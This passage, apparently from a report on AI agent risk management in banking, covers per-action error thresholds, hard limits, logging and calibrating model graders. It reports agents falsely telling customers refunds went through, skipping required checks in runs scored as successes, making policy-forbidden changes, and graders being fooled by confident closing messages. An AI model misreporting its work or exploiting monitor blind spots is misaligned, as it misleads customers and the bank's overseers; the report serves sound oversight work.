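An agent can also do harm by failing to act. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a framework for classifying unsafe agent behaviour, lists inaction as a failure mode. But when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, it makes no tool call, so the refund log contains no error.

If the agent wrongly denied 100 customers refunds of 40 dollars each, those customers would lose 4,000 dollars in total, slightly more than the example's monthly loss before the update. The refund error rate could stay at 0.1% throughout because it counts only refunds issued wrongly, so an agent that refused every refund would make no such errors.

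To find missed actions, the bank has to decide what each customer request called for and compare that with what the agent did. It can then add a second term to the loss formula for each class: the number of missed actions multiplied by their average cost. Missed and wrong actions may have very different costs. For example, failing to block a stolen card could cost far more than blocking a card by mistake.

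It is useful to count tasks as well as actions because a task, meaning everything a customer asked for, can fail even if every action the agent took was correct. Small error rates also add up over a task. If a task needs ten actions and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 90% of the time.

When only actions are counted, extra lookups can also raise average accuracy. If the updated agent made twice as many lookups at the same error rate, its average accuracy would rise from 99.44% to 99.47%, but it would still issue 20 wrong refunds. Anthropic acknowledges a similar distortion in its own sample, which overrepresents agents that work in many small steps.

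Task success can also miss risk, since the marketing agent completed most of its tasks despite its high residual risk. Measuring errors in money shows their size, but a single large refund can dominate a month's total, and a privacy breach may not appear in it. For most purposes, the bank should count errors per action within each class. It can use tasks to find missed actions and harmful sequences, and money to compare losses across classes.

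### Published schemes, and whether raters agree

There is no standard way to classify an agent's actions. About 140 experts at a workshop held by NIST, the American standards institute, discussed several ways to classify agent tools, including by what a tool does, what it can access and how much risk it carries.

Many published schemes rely heavily on whether an action can be undone. In Zheng, Liao and colleagues' *WebGuard* (2025), trained annotators labelled 4,939 website actions as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Adding an item to a shopping cart is low-risk because the user can easily undo it and it affects nobody else, while posting a public review is high-risk.

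Hsu, who once ran the OCC, and colleagues propose the most detailed scheme for finance. It has twelve classes of action, from reading data to creating other agents, and five tiers of autonomy. A bank would state which classes an agent may and may not use. The agent would also have to meet every minimum standard to receive a reliability profile, however good its average performance.

Even with twelve classes, it isn't obvious where a refund belongs. Under the scheme, it could be a "bounded" transaction, like blocking a card, which is partially reversible, or it could count as moving funds, which is irreversible.

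*Recursive Governance* (2026) gives tools weights from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible changes such as wire transfers. It warns that adding up the weights of an agent's tools can give a harmless agent a high score. Forty read-only tools, for instance, would score the same as four that make irreversible changes.

These weights were meant to rate tools, not to measure how much harm an error does. If the bank used them for that, it would again conclude that the update had helped. The weighted total for lookups and refunds would fall from 455 to 325, because an irreversible change has only ten times the weight of a read. Messages wouldn't affect the comparison, since their error rate didn't change. A scale that ranks actions correctly can therefore still lead the bank to the wrong conclusion when it adds up weighted errors.

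A scheme is also of limited use if two people would put the same action in different classes. Several researchers have measured agreement, some with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had three AI models grade agents' actions on a seven-level severity scale. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people rated the risk of tool calls that agents had carried out. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tools from their names and descriptions alone.

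| Scheme | What raters judged | Levels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owiredu-Ashley | 188 records of agents under attack | 7 | Alpha of 0.91 among three models |
| *AgentBoundary* | Completed tool calls | 4 | 91.5% exact agreement among people |
| Li and colleagues | 6,108 tools in two collections | 5 | Alpha of 0.52 and 0.86 among three models |
| Hsu and colleagues | Bank agents | 12 | Still to be tested |

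Raters seem to agree more when they can see what an agent did, although the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. In Li and colleagues' study, one human expert rated 150 of the tools and gave the same label as the final dataset only 60% of the time. The larger disagreements mainly involved tools with vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data, and the expert rated these tools as riskier than the dataset did.

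The high scores also need careful interpretation. In *AgentBoundary*, counting ratings one level apart as agreement raises the agreement rate only from 91.5% to 91.7%, so when people disagreed, they almost always differed by at least two levels on a four-level scale. Owiredu-Ashley's three models agreed closely with one another, but all underrated every sequence of actions that grew more harmful from step to step.

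A bank could ask two employees to sort the same list of actions independently before it relies on its risk classes. Where they disagree, the bank can clarify the description and use the stricter class until they agree.

### Why an average is still worth keeping

Average accuracy has one advantage because it draws on much more data. Suppose a change raised each of the agent's original error rates by a fifth. The bank would see about 198 more errors a month across all actions, but only 0.2 more wrong refunds. The average might show the problem within days, while the refund figures could take many months.

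A broad decline of this kind is plausible because the agent uses the same model and instructions for every action. If it starts misreading account records, the errors will probably show up first in lookups, because lookups are so frequent, and some will later lead to wrong refunds.

A fall in the average is therefore a good reason to investigate, even if no class of action has crossed its own threshold. A steady or rising average is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because more accurate lookups can hide a large increase in wrong refunds.

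## Setting a threshold for each class of action

A bank can work out a threshold for each class of action from the loss it is willing to accept. Rearranging the loss formula gives

t = B / (n × c),

where t is the tolerated error rate, B the monthly loss the bank accepts from the class, n the number of actions a month and c the average cost of an error. Suppose the bank accepts 10,000 dollars a month from wrong refunds, 5,000 from wrong messages and 500 from wrong lookups.

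| Action | Accepted monthly loss | Tolerated error rate | Errors allowed a month | Rate before update | Rate after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | $10,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Messages | $5,000 | 2.8% | 250 | 1% | 1% |
| Lookups | $500 | 5.6% | 5,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

After the update, the agent exceeds its error threshold only for refunds, even though its average accuracy is 99.4%. An agent with an average accuracy of 94.7% could stay within all three thresholds, which together allow 5,255 errors a month.

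These thresholds count only wrong actions, so the bank needs a separate limit for refunds the agent wrongly refuses. If each wrongful refusal costs the bank 40 dollars and it accepts losses of 2,000 dollars a month from them, it can tolerate 50 wrongful refusals a month.

### Where the accepted loss comes from

B is the bank's decision about how much harm to accept, so monitoring data can't supply it. The bank can check its choice against the record of the staff who used to do the work. If they got 0.3% of refunds wrong, their errors would have cost 6,000 dollars a month at the same volume, and an allowance of 10,000 dollars would let the agent do worse than they did. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, takes human performance as the standard for success, but expects people to trust generative AI only if it does better.

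The OCC's framework for examiners (2026) does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI. A bank can therefore allocate B from its existing limit for operational losses, meaning losses from mistakes, fraud and failed systems.

Some harm can't be converted into dollars. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, argue that there is no defensible way to put a dollar value on an exposed customer record. They would have the finance department set the limit for financial loss, the privacy office the limit for exposed data and the compliance department the limit for broken rules. A risk committee or the board would decide any trade-offs between them.

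### A warning level and a stop level

Refunds need two alert levels, so that staff can find out why they are going wrong before the losses reach the limit. At the warning level, someone investigates the errors while the agent keeps issuing refunds. At the stop level, the agent loses its authority to issue refunds, but it can still look up accounts and send messages.

The two responses have very different costs, and this is what separates the levels. The bank pays for an inquiry or a stop whether or not the problem turns out to be real, but avoids a loss only if it is. Acting is worthwhile on average when

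P > F / M,

where P is the probability that the agent has really got worse, F the cost of acting, all of it wasted on a false alarm, and M the loss from missing a real breach. After the update, wrong refunds cost 38,000 dollars a month more than before. If an inquiry takes an analyst a day and costs 500 dollars, it is worth starting once P passes 1.3%. If a stop means that staff handle 1,000 refunds at 15 dollars each, it costs 15,000 dollars and is worth ordering once P passes 39%. Were a stop nearly as cheap as an inquiry, one level would do.

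A breach of the lookup threshold should prompt an inquiry rather than a stop. Even if the agent got every lookup wrong, the direct loss would be 9,000 dollars a month, far less than the cost of having staff do the 90,000 lookups. The refund threshold can catch any wrong refunds that bad lookups cause.

The bank then has to turn these probabilities into counts. The tolerated rate sets the stop level at the sixth wrong refund in a month. The warning should come early enough for the bank to finish an inquiry before that. The updated agent makes a wrong refund about every day and a half, so it would make two more during a three-day inquiry. A warning at the third wrong refund, or 0.3% of the month's volume, would come on about the fifth day, and the sixth error on about the ninth. If the bank noticed each error at once, it would lose about 12,000 dollars before the stop instead of 40,000 over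 the month. A warning at the second error would come sooner, but a healthy agent would trigger it by chance about three times a year, compared with about once a year for a warning at the third.

It helps to count errors against the monthly allowance rather than calculate a running rate. One error in the first 50 refunds of the month is a 2% error rate, which would stop a good agent.

Raising the threshold for an alarm can greatly delay detection. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulates a monitor that measures, in standard deviations, how far a fraud-screening model has drifted from its normal behaviour. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to four roughly doubled the average delay, from 18 batches of transactions to 35. At five, the monitor missed a fifth of the drifts. At three, the false alarm rate stayed below 0.5%, which seems acceptable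 in exchange for faster detection.

A bank can use more than two levels. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes increasingly strict responses, from extra logging through pausing and human confirmation to blocking the action or isolating the system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests that levels could also vary with how reversible an action is and how much risk has built up during a session, but poses this as an open research question. A bank starting out will probably find two fixed levels easier to explain and audit.

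A stop level is only credible if the bank can manage without the agent. Breeden warns that owners of a faulty system are under extreme pressure to leave it running if they have no replacement, and recommends setting both the limits and the fallback in advance. In the refund example, a fallback is fairly easy to provide, because one employee could handle about 33 refunds a day, at ten minutes each, in less than a working day.

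### Hard limits

Some actions have no acceptable error rate. American banks must report suspicious activity to the government, and the law forbids them to tell the customer concerned. If the agent mentions such a report to that customer in a chat, the disclosure breaks the law even if the other 8,999 messages that month were fine. The bank should treat one such event as a breach.

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) separates two decisions that a single threshold tends to combine. The decision to block an action depends on whether it breaks a rule. An error rate is useful for the slower decision of whether to review the agent as a whole. The bank's software should therefore block a prohibited payment immediately, even if the agent has made no other mistakes that year.

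A hard limit is a rule that the bank's own software enforces before an action takes effect. It can restrict the amount, the count or the permission itself:

- Amount: the agent can't make a single refund above 2,500 dollars.
- Count or total: the agent can't issue more than 60 refunds, or 10,000 dollars' worth, in a day.
- Permission: the agent has no tool for changing the phone number that receives security codes.

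*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* recommends one limit on each action and another on the rolling total. An action above its limit goes to an employee, since refusing it automatically could harm a customer who is owed the money. If the agent exceeds the limit on the rolling total, it loses the authority to act alone until someone reviews it. Neither limit depends on the model's confidence, which matters because a model can misread a request with high confidence.

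*RATION* (2026) checks each tool call before it runs and blocks any call that breaks an explicit rule. It also sets a softer limit on cumulative activity. When a call would exceed that limit, the system holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the limit to 1.5 times its old value to avoid constant interruptions. After three interventions, the limit is about 3.4 times its starting value. Raising the limit this way may be reasonable for spotting unusual activity, but it would be a poor way to manage a threshold meant to stop the agent.

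Nagaraj and Lee offer a mathematical argument for prevention. They measure risk by the average loss in the worst 1% of customer sessions. If an irreversible error costs at least θ dollars and occurs in a share p of sessions, with p below 1%, that average is at least

θ × p / 0.01.

In their example, θ is 50,000 dollars and p is about 0.59%, which gives nearly 30,000 dollars, against a limit of 2,500. Faster detection and better recovery can't bring the figure under the limit, because neither helps with an irreversible loss. The error has to become rarer, occurring in at most one session in 2,000 with these figures.

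Nagaraj and Lee assume in their proof that reviewers can't stop the action in time. If reviewers catch some of these errors, the minimum loss shrinks in proportion, and they would need to catch at least 92% of the errors to meet the limit. The numbers are illustrative, but a bank that relies on human approval for its most dangerous actions could run the same calculation with its own figures.

### When the average cost misleads

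The threshold formula uses an average cost, which works badly if a few errors cause most of the loss. Suppose that, without a limit on refund size, 95 out of 100 wrong refunds cost 400 dollars each and the other five cost 32,400 each. The average is still 2,000 dollars, so the bank still tolerates five wrong refunds a month and plans to lose 10,000 dollars. In about three months out of four, all five are small and the bank loses 2,000 dollars. In the remaining months it loses 34,000 or more.

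A hard limit on refund amounts, or the separate class for larger refunds, removes most of this problem by keeping expensive errors out of the average.

Attacks make the average even less reliable. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, an attacker who manipulates the agent makes a harmful action more likely, harder to reverse and wider in its effects, all at once. The expected loss was 2.1 times what the bank would get by estimating these three factors separately and multiplying them. Attacks occurred in 3% of sessions but caused 98% of the worst 1%. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible for a bank, where fraudsters have good reason to look for weaknesses.

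Errors can also share a cause when there is no attacker. If the agent misreads a fee rule that applies to a third of complaints, it could issue 11 wrong refunds in a day, twice its monthly allowance. A monthly report would come much too late, but the daily cap on refunds limits the losses even before anyone has found an error.

If the bank runs three agents on one model and accepts losses of up to 10,000 dollars a month from each, a single update could push all three over their limits at once. Nagaraj and Lee treat failures of agents on a shared model as almost perfectly correlated, so the bank should also decide whether it can bear the combined loss of 30,000 dollars a month.

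### When volumes change

If refunds double to 2,000 a month and the accepted loss stays at 10,000 dollars, the tolerated rate falls to 0.25%. The allowance is still five wrong refunds, because B / c hasn't changed. Keeping the allowance fixed is right if the bank cares about its total loss. If refunds doubled because the bank gained customers, it may prefer to raise the accepted loss in line with volume and keep the rate at 0.5%.

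A fall in volume is riskier. At 100 refunds a month, the formula would allow an error rate of 5%, and customers would be ten times as likely to receive a wrong refund as the bank originally intended. A simple safeguard is to let the formula lower the tolerated rate but require a new decision to raise it.

### If the cost estimates are wrong

The costs are guesses, and errors in them affect the thresholds. The refund threshold is inversely proportional to the cost, so a cost estimate that is three times too high makes the threshold three times too low.

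| True cost of a wrong refund | Tolerated error rate | Wrong refunds allowed a month |
|---|---|---|
| $667 | 1.5% | 15 |
| $2,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| $6,000 | 0.17% | 1 |

In all three rows, the old agent's error rate of 0.1% is within the threshold and the updated agent's rate of 2% is not. The same is true for any cost between 500 and 10,000 dollars. The cost estimate matters much more if the agent's error rate is around 0.5% or 1%, and a bank should then spend time improving the estimate. At 6,000 dollars, a healthy agent would also often exceed its allowance by chance.

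A bank can make its guess at severity easier to check by splitting it into parts. Nagaraj and Lee calculate severity as the size of the harm multiplied by the share that the bank fails to correct. If wrong refunds each do 2,500 dollars of harm, and the bank notices 40% of them in time and fully corrects half of those, it avoids a fifth of the harm, which leaves an average of 2,000 dollars per wrong refund. The bank can get each of these figures from complaint and recovery records.

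Bias in the estimates is harder to deal with than imprecision. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* points out that banks price fraud losses carefully, because those appear on a statement, but seldom price the harm to a customer whose legitimate payment they decline. In its simulation, a false decline counted one-tenth as much as a missed fraud. A retrained model declined 25% of one group's legitimate payments, up from 11%. The total cost of errors rose by only 3%, partly because other customers fared better, and never set off the alarm. A loss-based threshold has the same weakness, so a bank should also compare error rates between groups of customers.

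Another objection comes from the long debate over risk matrices, which are grids with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other, and each cell labelled, for example, low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) noted that little research had tested whether the matrices improve decisions, and showed that they can rank risks in the wrong order.

A two-by-two grid might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, with each scale split at 0.5. If rarer events are more severe, so that likelihood = 0.75 − severity, an event with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is "medium" because one of its scores is high. An event that scores 0.375 on both is "low". Yet the risk, likelihood times severity, is 0.065 for the "medium" event and 0.14 for the "low" one. Every "medium" event that fits this formula carries less risk than every "low" one, so a manager would set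 priorities better by picking at random than by following the grid.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested the criticism on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Severe infections were rarer, as the criticism requires, but the matrix put none of the 12 in the wrong order. It did so only after the researchers added invented cases that fitted the same pattern. However, the "low" label covered risks differing by a factor of 1,000, and the researchers concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them. *What's wrong with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2023) replies that many critics blame the tool for flaws in the method.

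The threshold formula avoids the inversion because it multiplies actual rates and costs, and the four classes depend on impact alone. Wide labels are still a problem, since costs within the serious class span a factor of 100. If a class contains several actions, the bank should base c on the most expensive one or split the class.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* recommends that a team other than the one responsible for the agent's accuracy approve the cost estimates and ceilings, and that the bank track changes to the estimates separately from changes to the model. The records then show a raised threshold as a change of policy. This matters most just after a breach, when raising the threshold is the easiest way to clear it. New evidence about costs is a good reason to raise a threshold, but the agent's failure to meet it is not.

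### Published thresholds

Because supervisors leave the figures to each bank, the published values come mainly from researchers.

| Source | Value | Justification given |
|---|---|---|
| Mirto and colleagues | Escalate if over 2% of recent actions are unsafe, or if under 95% of handoffs succeed; block medication advice based on data over 60 minutes old | Illustrative, and not a recommendation |
| Nagaraj and Lee | Average loss of at most $2,500 in the worst 1% of sessions; a catastrophic loss in at most one session in 1,000 | Illustrative |
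| *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* | Alarm at three standard deviations for fraud decisions and four for trading | Missed drift in fraud decisions could break fair-lending law; tested in simulation |
| *RATION* | Raise a soft limit to 1.5 times its value after each intervention | Avoids repeated interruptions |

None of these values is based on losses caused by an agent used by a bank. The choice between three and four standard deviations is the best justified because it is based on the consequences of a missed alarm, but it determines how much evidence an alarm needs, not how many errors a bank should accept.

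Copying even a low limit, such as Mirto and colleagues' 2%, could do real damage. The updated agent gets exactly 2% of its refunds wrong, so it would stay within that limit while costing the bank 40,000 dollars a month.

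## Measuring an agent's errors in live use

A wrong refund and a right one look alike in the bank's systems, because in both cases the tool ran and the money moved. To count the wrong ones, the bank needs to record each action in enough detail to judge it later, and it needs a reliable way to judge it.

### What to log for each action

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* list the details a program can log about each model request and tool call. These details cover most of what a bank needs, but several of the most useful fields are off by default.

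| What to record | Example | OpenTelemetry's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the agent saw | The complaint, the account records, the bank's instructions | Off by default |
| Tool and arguments | Refund, $40, account X | Tool name recommended, arguments off by default |
| Result | Paid, with the number of the ledger entry | Off by default |
| Approval | None, or who approved it and how long they took | No field for tool calls |
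| Model identifier the provider returned | A dated model version | Recommended |

With the default settings, the log would record that the agent issued a refund, but not the amount or the account that received it. These details can be sensitive, so OpenTelemetry suggests that live systems store such content separately, with its own access controls, and put a reference in the log. The bank would have to add the approval field itself. OpenTelemetry has since moved its AI fields to a separate repository, so the current list may differ.

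The standard distinguishes the model name the bank requested from the name the provider returned. If the bank requests an alias, the returned name can show that the alias now points to a new version, but it can't reveal changes the provider made under the same name. The bank can also use the returned name to count errors separately for each version.

### From the log to an error count

The bank can calculate its refund error rate in four steps:

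1. Select the month's refund calls. Suppose there are 1,030.
2. Remove the calls that had no effect. If 18 returned an error and the bank's software blocked 12, the agent issued 1,000 refunds.
3. Use each call's identifier to match it with any verdict on it, so that an error counts once even if both a customer and a reviewer report it.
4. Assign each error to the day the agent made it, and divide the month's errors by 1,000.

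For the updated agent, this gives 20 errors and a rate of 2%. The rate for a recent month can still rise, because some verdicts arrive late. If the bank instead counted each error on the day it discovered it, complaints about the old model version could count toward the new version's error rate.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested a simple rule that can find some of the wrongly refused refunds missing from the log. For each conversation, the rule compares whether the records should have changed with whether they did. Im suggests that a company could decide in advance which types of request should change the records. This is harder for fee complaints because the answer depends on the facts, so the bank would first have to apply its fee rules to the account. The rule also can't tell whether a refund was for the right amount.

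### Where the verdicts come from

No single source of evidence finds every kind of error. The delays and costs below are rough and will vary between banks.

| Source | Delay | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and reversals | Days to months | Low, since staff handle them anyway | Errors in the customer's favour |
| Reconciliation against the bank's records | Hours to a day | Low once it is running | Correct results reached in a forbidden way |
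| Human review | Days | Several dollars a case | Errors outside the sample, or that tired reviewers overlook |
| Model grader | Seconds | Cents or less a case | Errors that look plausible in the transcript |
| Refused permissions, retries, staff overrides | Almost none | Very low | Errors that cause no visible difficulty |

Complaints are weakest where the bank loses most, since a customer who receives 400 dollars by mistake has little reason to report it.

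Reconciliation can catch an agent that tells a customer a refund has gone through when the ledger shows none. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations and found that such false claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks. But reconciliation would miss an agent that paid a refund the customer was owed without first checking the customer's identity. According to Advani, *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that a similar benchmark had scored as successes.

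Breeden warns that human reviewers lose concentration when failures are rare, and a reviewer of the original agent would see about one wrong refund a month. Planting errors among the cases they review can help, as it can with approvals. Reviewers also disagree. Two people who labelled 120 conversations for Im at first agreed on policy compliance only 65% of the time. This rose to 74% after they settled on a clearer criterion.

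Early signs of error appear quickly but are ambiguous. In a second set of records, from agents that operate everyday apps, Advani found that repeated attempts at the same change were typical of failures the agents admitted, not of those they reported as successes. A rise in refused actions can also come from a fault in the safeguard. In one of Im's tests, an automated checker rejected a legitimate order change five times because it received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status was at character 950. The bank should therefore use these signs to decide where to look for errors, but leave them out of the error count.

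### Sampling by class

A random 1% of the bank's 100,000 monthly actions would contain about 900 lookups, 90 messages and ten refunds. Even for the updated agent, there would be an 82% chance that the sample contained no wrong refunds. It makes more sense to review every refund and only a few of the lookups.

| Class | Actions | Reviewed | Errors found | Actions each review represents | Estimated errors |
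|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Messages | 9,000 | 500 | 5 | 18 | 90 |
| Lookups | 90,000 | 400 | 2 | 225 | 450 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,900 | 27 | | 560 |

Reviewers found errors in 27 of 1,900 actions, or 1.4%, but that figure is too high for the agent as a whole because refunds make up more than half of the reviews. To get the overall rate, the bank weights each class by its volume nᵢ, as in the earlier formula for the average error rate:

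overall rate = Σ (nᵢ × xᵢ / rᵢ) / Σ nᵢ,

where rᵢ is the number of actions reviewed and xᵢ the number of errors found. The result is 560 errors in 100,000 actions, or 0.56%. One more wrong lookup in the sample would add 225 to the estimate, so small movements in the overall rate mean little.

The bank should choose messages and lookups at random within each class. This calculation should leave out cases that came from complaints, because they are much more likely than average to contain errors.

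Dividing a class further can also help. In a simulation in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), quality fell in only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fall, even when a strong grader checked 30% of the items, but a monitor that tracked each topic separately did. A bank could track refunds of overdraft fees and card fees separately, although each group would then contain fewer cases.

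If a review takes three minutes, checking 1,000 refunds takes 50 hours and costs about $4,500 at the rate assumed earlier for refund staff. That is more than wrong refunds cost in a normal month, though far less than the $40,000 they cost after the update. A bank may therefore want a model to read the refunds first.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

A model grader is a language model that reads the record of an action and judges whether it was right. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong actions that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right actions that it passes. The grader flags some actions correctly and some by mistake, so

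flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for transaction agents in live use, argues that evaluators should use a grader's miss rate to adjust the reported quality rather than just report the two together.

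Suppose the bank's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and it flags 1.5% of refunds in some month. The true error rate is 0.005 / 0.89, or about 0.56%. (It matches the overall rate above by coincidence.) About ten of the 15 flagged refunds are correct. A bank that treated every flag as an error would reach its stop level of six wrong refunds before mid-month, although the agent's error rate was only just above the tolerated 0.5%.

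The bank has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from refunds that people have also judged, and small differences in those estimates can greatly change the calculated error rate. Suppose the bank's 99% specificity came from a grader that wrongly flagged five of 500 correct refunds. If the grader had flagged three, the same calculation would put the true error rate at 1.0%, and if it had flagged seven, at 0.1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the best mix of correct and wrong cases for the human-labelled set. With the bank's figures, their rule gives about 21 correct refunds for every wrong one.

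Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected grader gives a steadier estimate than the human labels alone. The bank's grader doesn't meet this condition, mainly because wrong refunds are so rare that false flags outnumber them. It is more useful for choosing which refunds people should check. Staff could review the 15 flagged refunds, plus a random sample of the rest to see what the grader misses. Breeden proposes a similar division of work, in which the grader compares each message with a list of statements that should be true and sends doubtful cases to people. For a refund, one statement might be that the ledger contains the charge being refunded.

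The correction also assumes that the grader is equally good at judging every model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had graders mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Using one model's figures to correct both models' results could make the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. After a provider update, the bank should therefore have people judge some of the new version's refunds before it compares corrected error rates.

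### How well graders judge agents

A specificity of 99% may be optimistic. Im ran customer-service agents through 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations and had people label 120 of them. In 11 of the 120, the agent made a change that company policy forbade, and in 55 the labelers found nothing wrong.

| Checker | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
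| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule comparing expected and actual changes | 0 | 2 |

The weaker grader was too lenient, and the stronger one was far too strict when given the policy document. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed correct refunds as often as it failed these conversations when it didn't have the policy, it would flag about 200 of the bank's 1,000 monthly refunds. Im deliberately included conversations that the checkers disagreed on, so the rate may be lower in ordinary use. Newer models may also do better.

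A model can give consistent verdicts that are often wrong. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the conversations, yet by Im's estimate it wrongly passed 39.9% of them. The simple rule did well partly because the benchmark supplied the expected answers. It still caught only 24 of the 53 conversations in which the agent made a wrong decision about changing the records, mostly because it ignores what the change contains.

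Advani's graders had similar trouble with false claims of success. None of the set-ups, across five models, scored above 0.65 on A, the quantity used earlier to calculate the Gini, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Confident closing messages seemed to mislead the graders. When allowed to flag one conversation in ten, a much simpler program that learned which words and phrases go with false claims found 72% of those claims, while the best grader found 13%. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, and its accuracy fell when it moved between airline and retail tasks, so a bank would have to train it on its own conversations.

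The information a grader is given can matter as much as the model it uses. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used 400 labelled runs of a simulated support desk, with errors inserted into some of the records. Given only the customer's request and the final reply, a grader could not detect four kinds of error that left the reply unchanged. It flagged 34% to 76% of them, but it flagged the matching error-free runs just as often. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these errors and none of 100 error-free runs. Similar instructions didn't improve Advani's graders much, perhaps because an agent's own errors are harder to recognise than errors inserted into scripted runs.

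Raw agreement with people or with another check can also mislead. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a grader and an automatic check agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 records, but their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect. At the bank, a grader that passed every refund after the update would agree with the truth 98% of the time and find none of the 20 errors. Graders also raise the most false alarms about rare kinds of error. In Lù and colleagues' *AgentRewardBench* (2025), only about 7% of the harmful side effects that GPT-4o mini reported in web agents' records were real.

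Graders did better in some studies. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 931 human-labelled records of agents using phone apps. The best grader was right 90.9% of the time, and pairs of human labellers agreed on 88.4% of records. About half of these records were failures, so grading them is much easier than grading refunds with an error rate below 1%. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), graders that had notes on what each step should achieve agreed with people at a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92, though on samples of only 42 and 31 steps.

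### When the grader's own model changes

The bank's grader also runs on a provider's model. If its specificity falls from 99% to 98.5%, the flagged rate in the example rises from 1.5% to 2.0%, even though the agent hasn't changed. A correction that still uses the old specificity would then estimate the true error rate at 1.12%, twice the actual rate.

Changing the model behind a grader can greatly affect its errors. Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of the same grading method varied by 5.6 to 10.5 percentage points depending on the model, and that one model tended to be too strict and another too lenient. In *iOSWorld* (2026), which compared graders on 128 human-labelled phone records, GPT-5.4 rejected too many successful runs, while every other grader accepted too many failed ones.

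To guard against this, the bank can keep a fixed set of refunds that people have judged and have the grader mark them again every week. Neither the refunds nor the human verdicts change, so a lasting change in the results must come from the grader. The set has to be fairly large because the drop in specificity would raise false flags only from two to three among 200 correct refunds, but from about 20 to 30 among 2,000. Reviewing every refund for two months would supply enough correct cases. Wrong refunds are much rarer, so the bank may have to write some examples to test the grader's sensitivity.

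Li tested this approach by mixing human-labelled items into a stream of live ones. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader without notice, the method identified a change in the grader in all 60 runs. When stricter grading instructions distorted the live results, it correctly attributed the distortion to the grader in 110 of 120 runs.

If the live results and the fixed set both trigger an alarm at about the same time, Li's method attributes both alarms to a change in the grader, because its verdicts on live items can no longer be trusted. The agent may have changed too, especially if it runs on the same model as the grader. A bank can reduce the risk of both changing at once by grading with a pinned version of a different provider's model.

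When the bank upgrades the grader on purpose, it should grade the fixed set with both versions. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three openly available models as graders of research proposals. The newer Qwen was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient. The newer Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, though its written comments were still specific to each one.

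Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating if only the average score has moved, regrading the cases if their order has changed, and not deploying a grader that no longer tells cases apart. Their audit takes about 200 calls, but its result depends on the cases chosen. The newer Gemma looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a specially assembled set but only 0.11 stricter on a broader one, where the difference could have been chance. The bank's fixed set should therefore include plenty of ordinary refunds as well as difficult ones.

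## Telling a real breach from chance

Even if every verdict on a refund were correct, the number of wrong refunds would vary from month to month by chance. The bank's original agent makes one wrong refund a month on average, but it makes none in 37% of months and three or more in 8%. The bank has to decide how many errors are enough to conclude that the agent has got worse, and how many clean refunds are enough to conclude that it is fine. It can answer such questions quickly for lookups, because there are 90,000 a month, but there are only 1,000 refunds a month, and they matter far more.

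### What a clean record shows

Suppose the agent issues n refunds without an error. If its true error rate is p and errors are independent of one another, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives this run a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.
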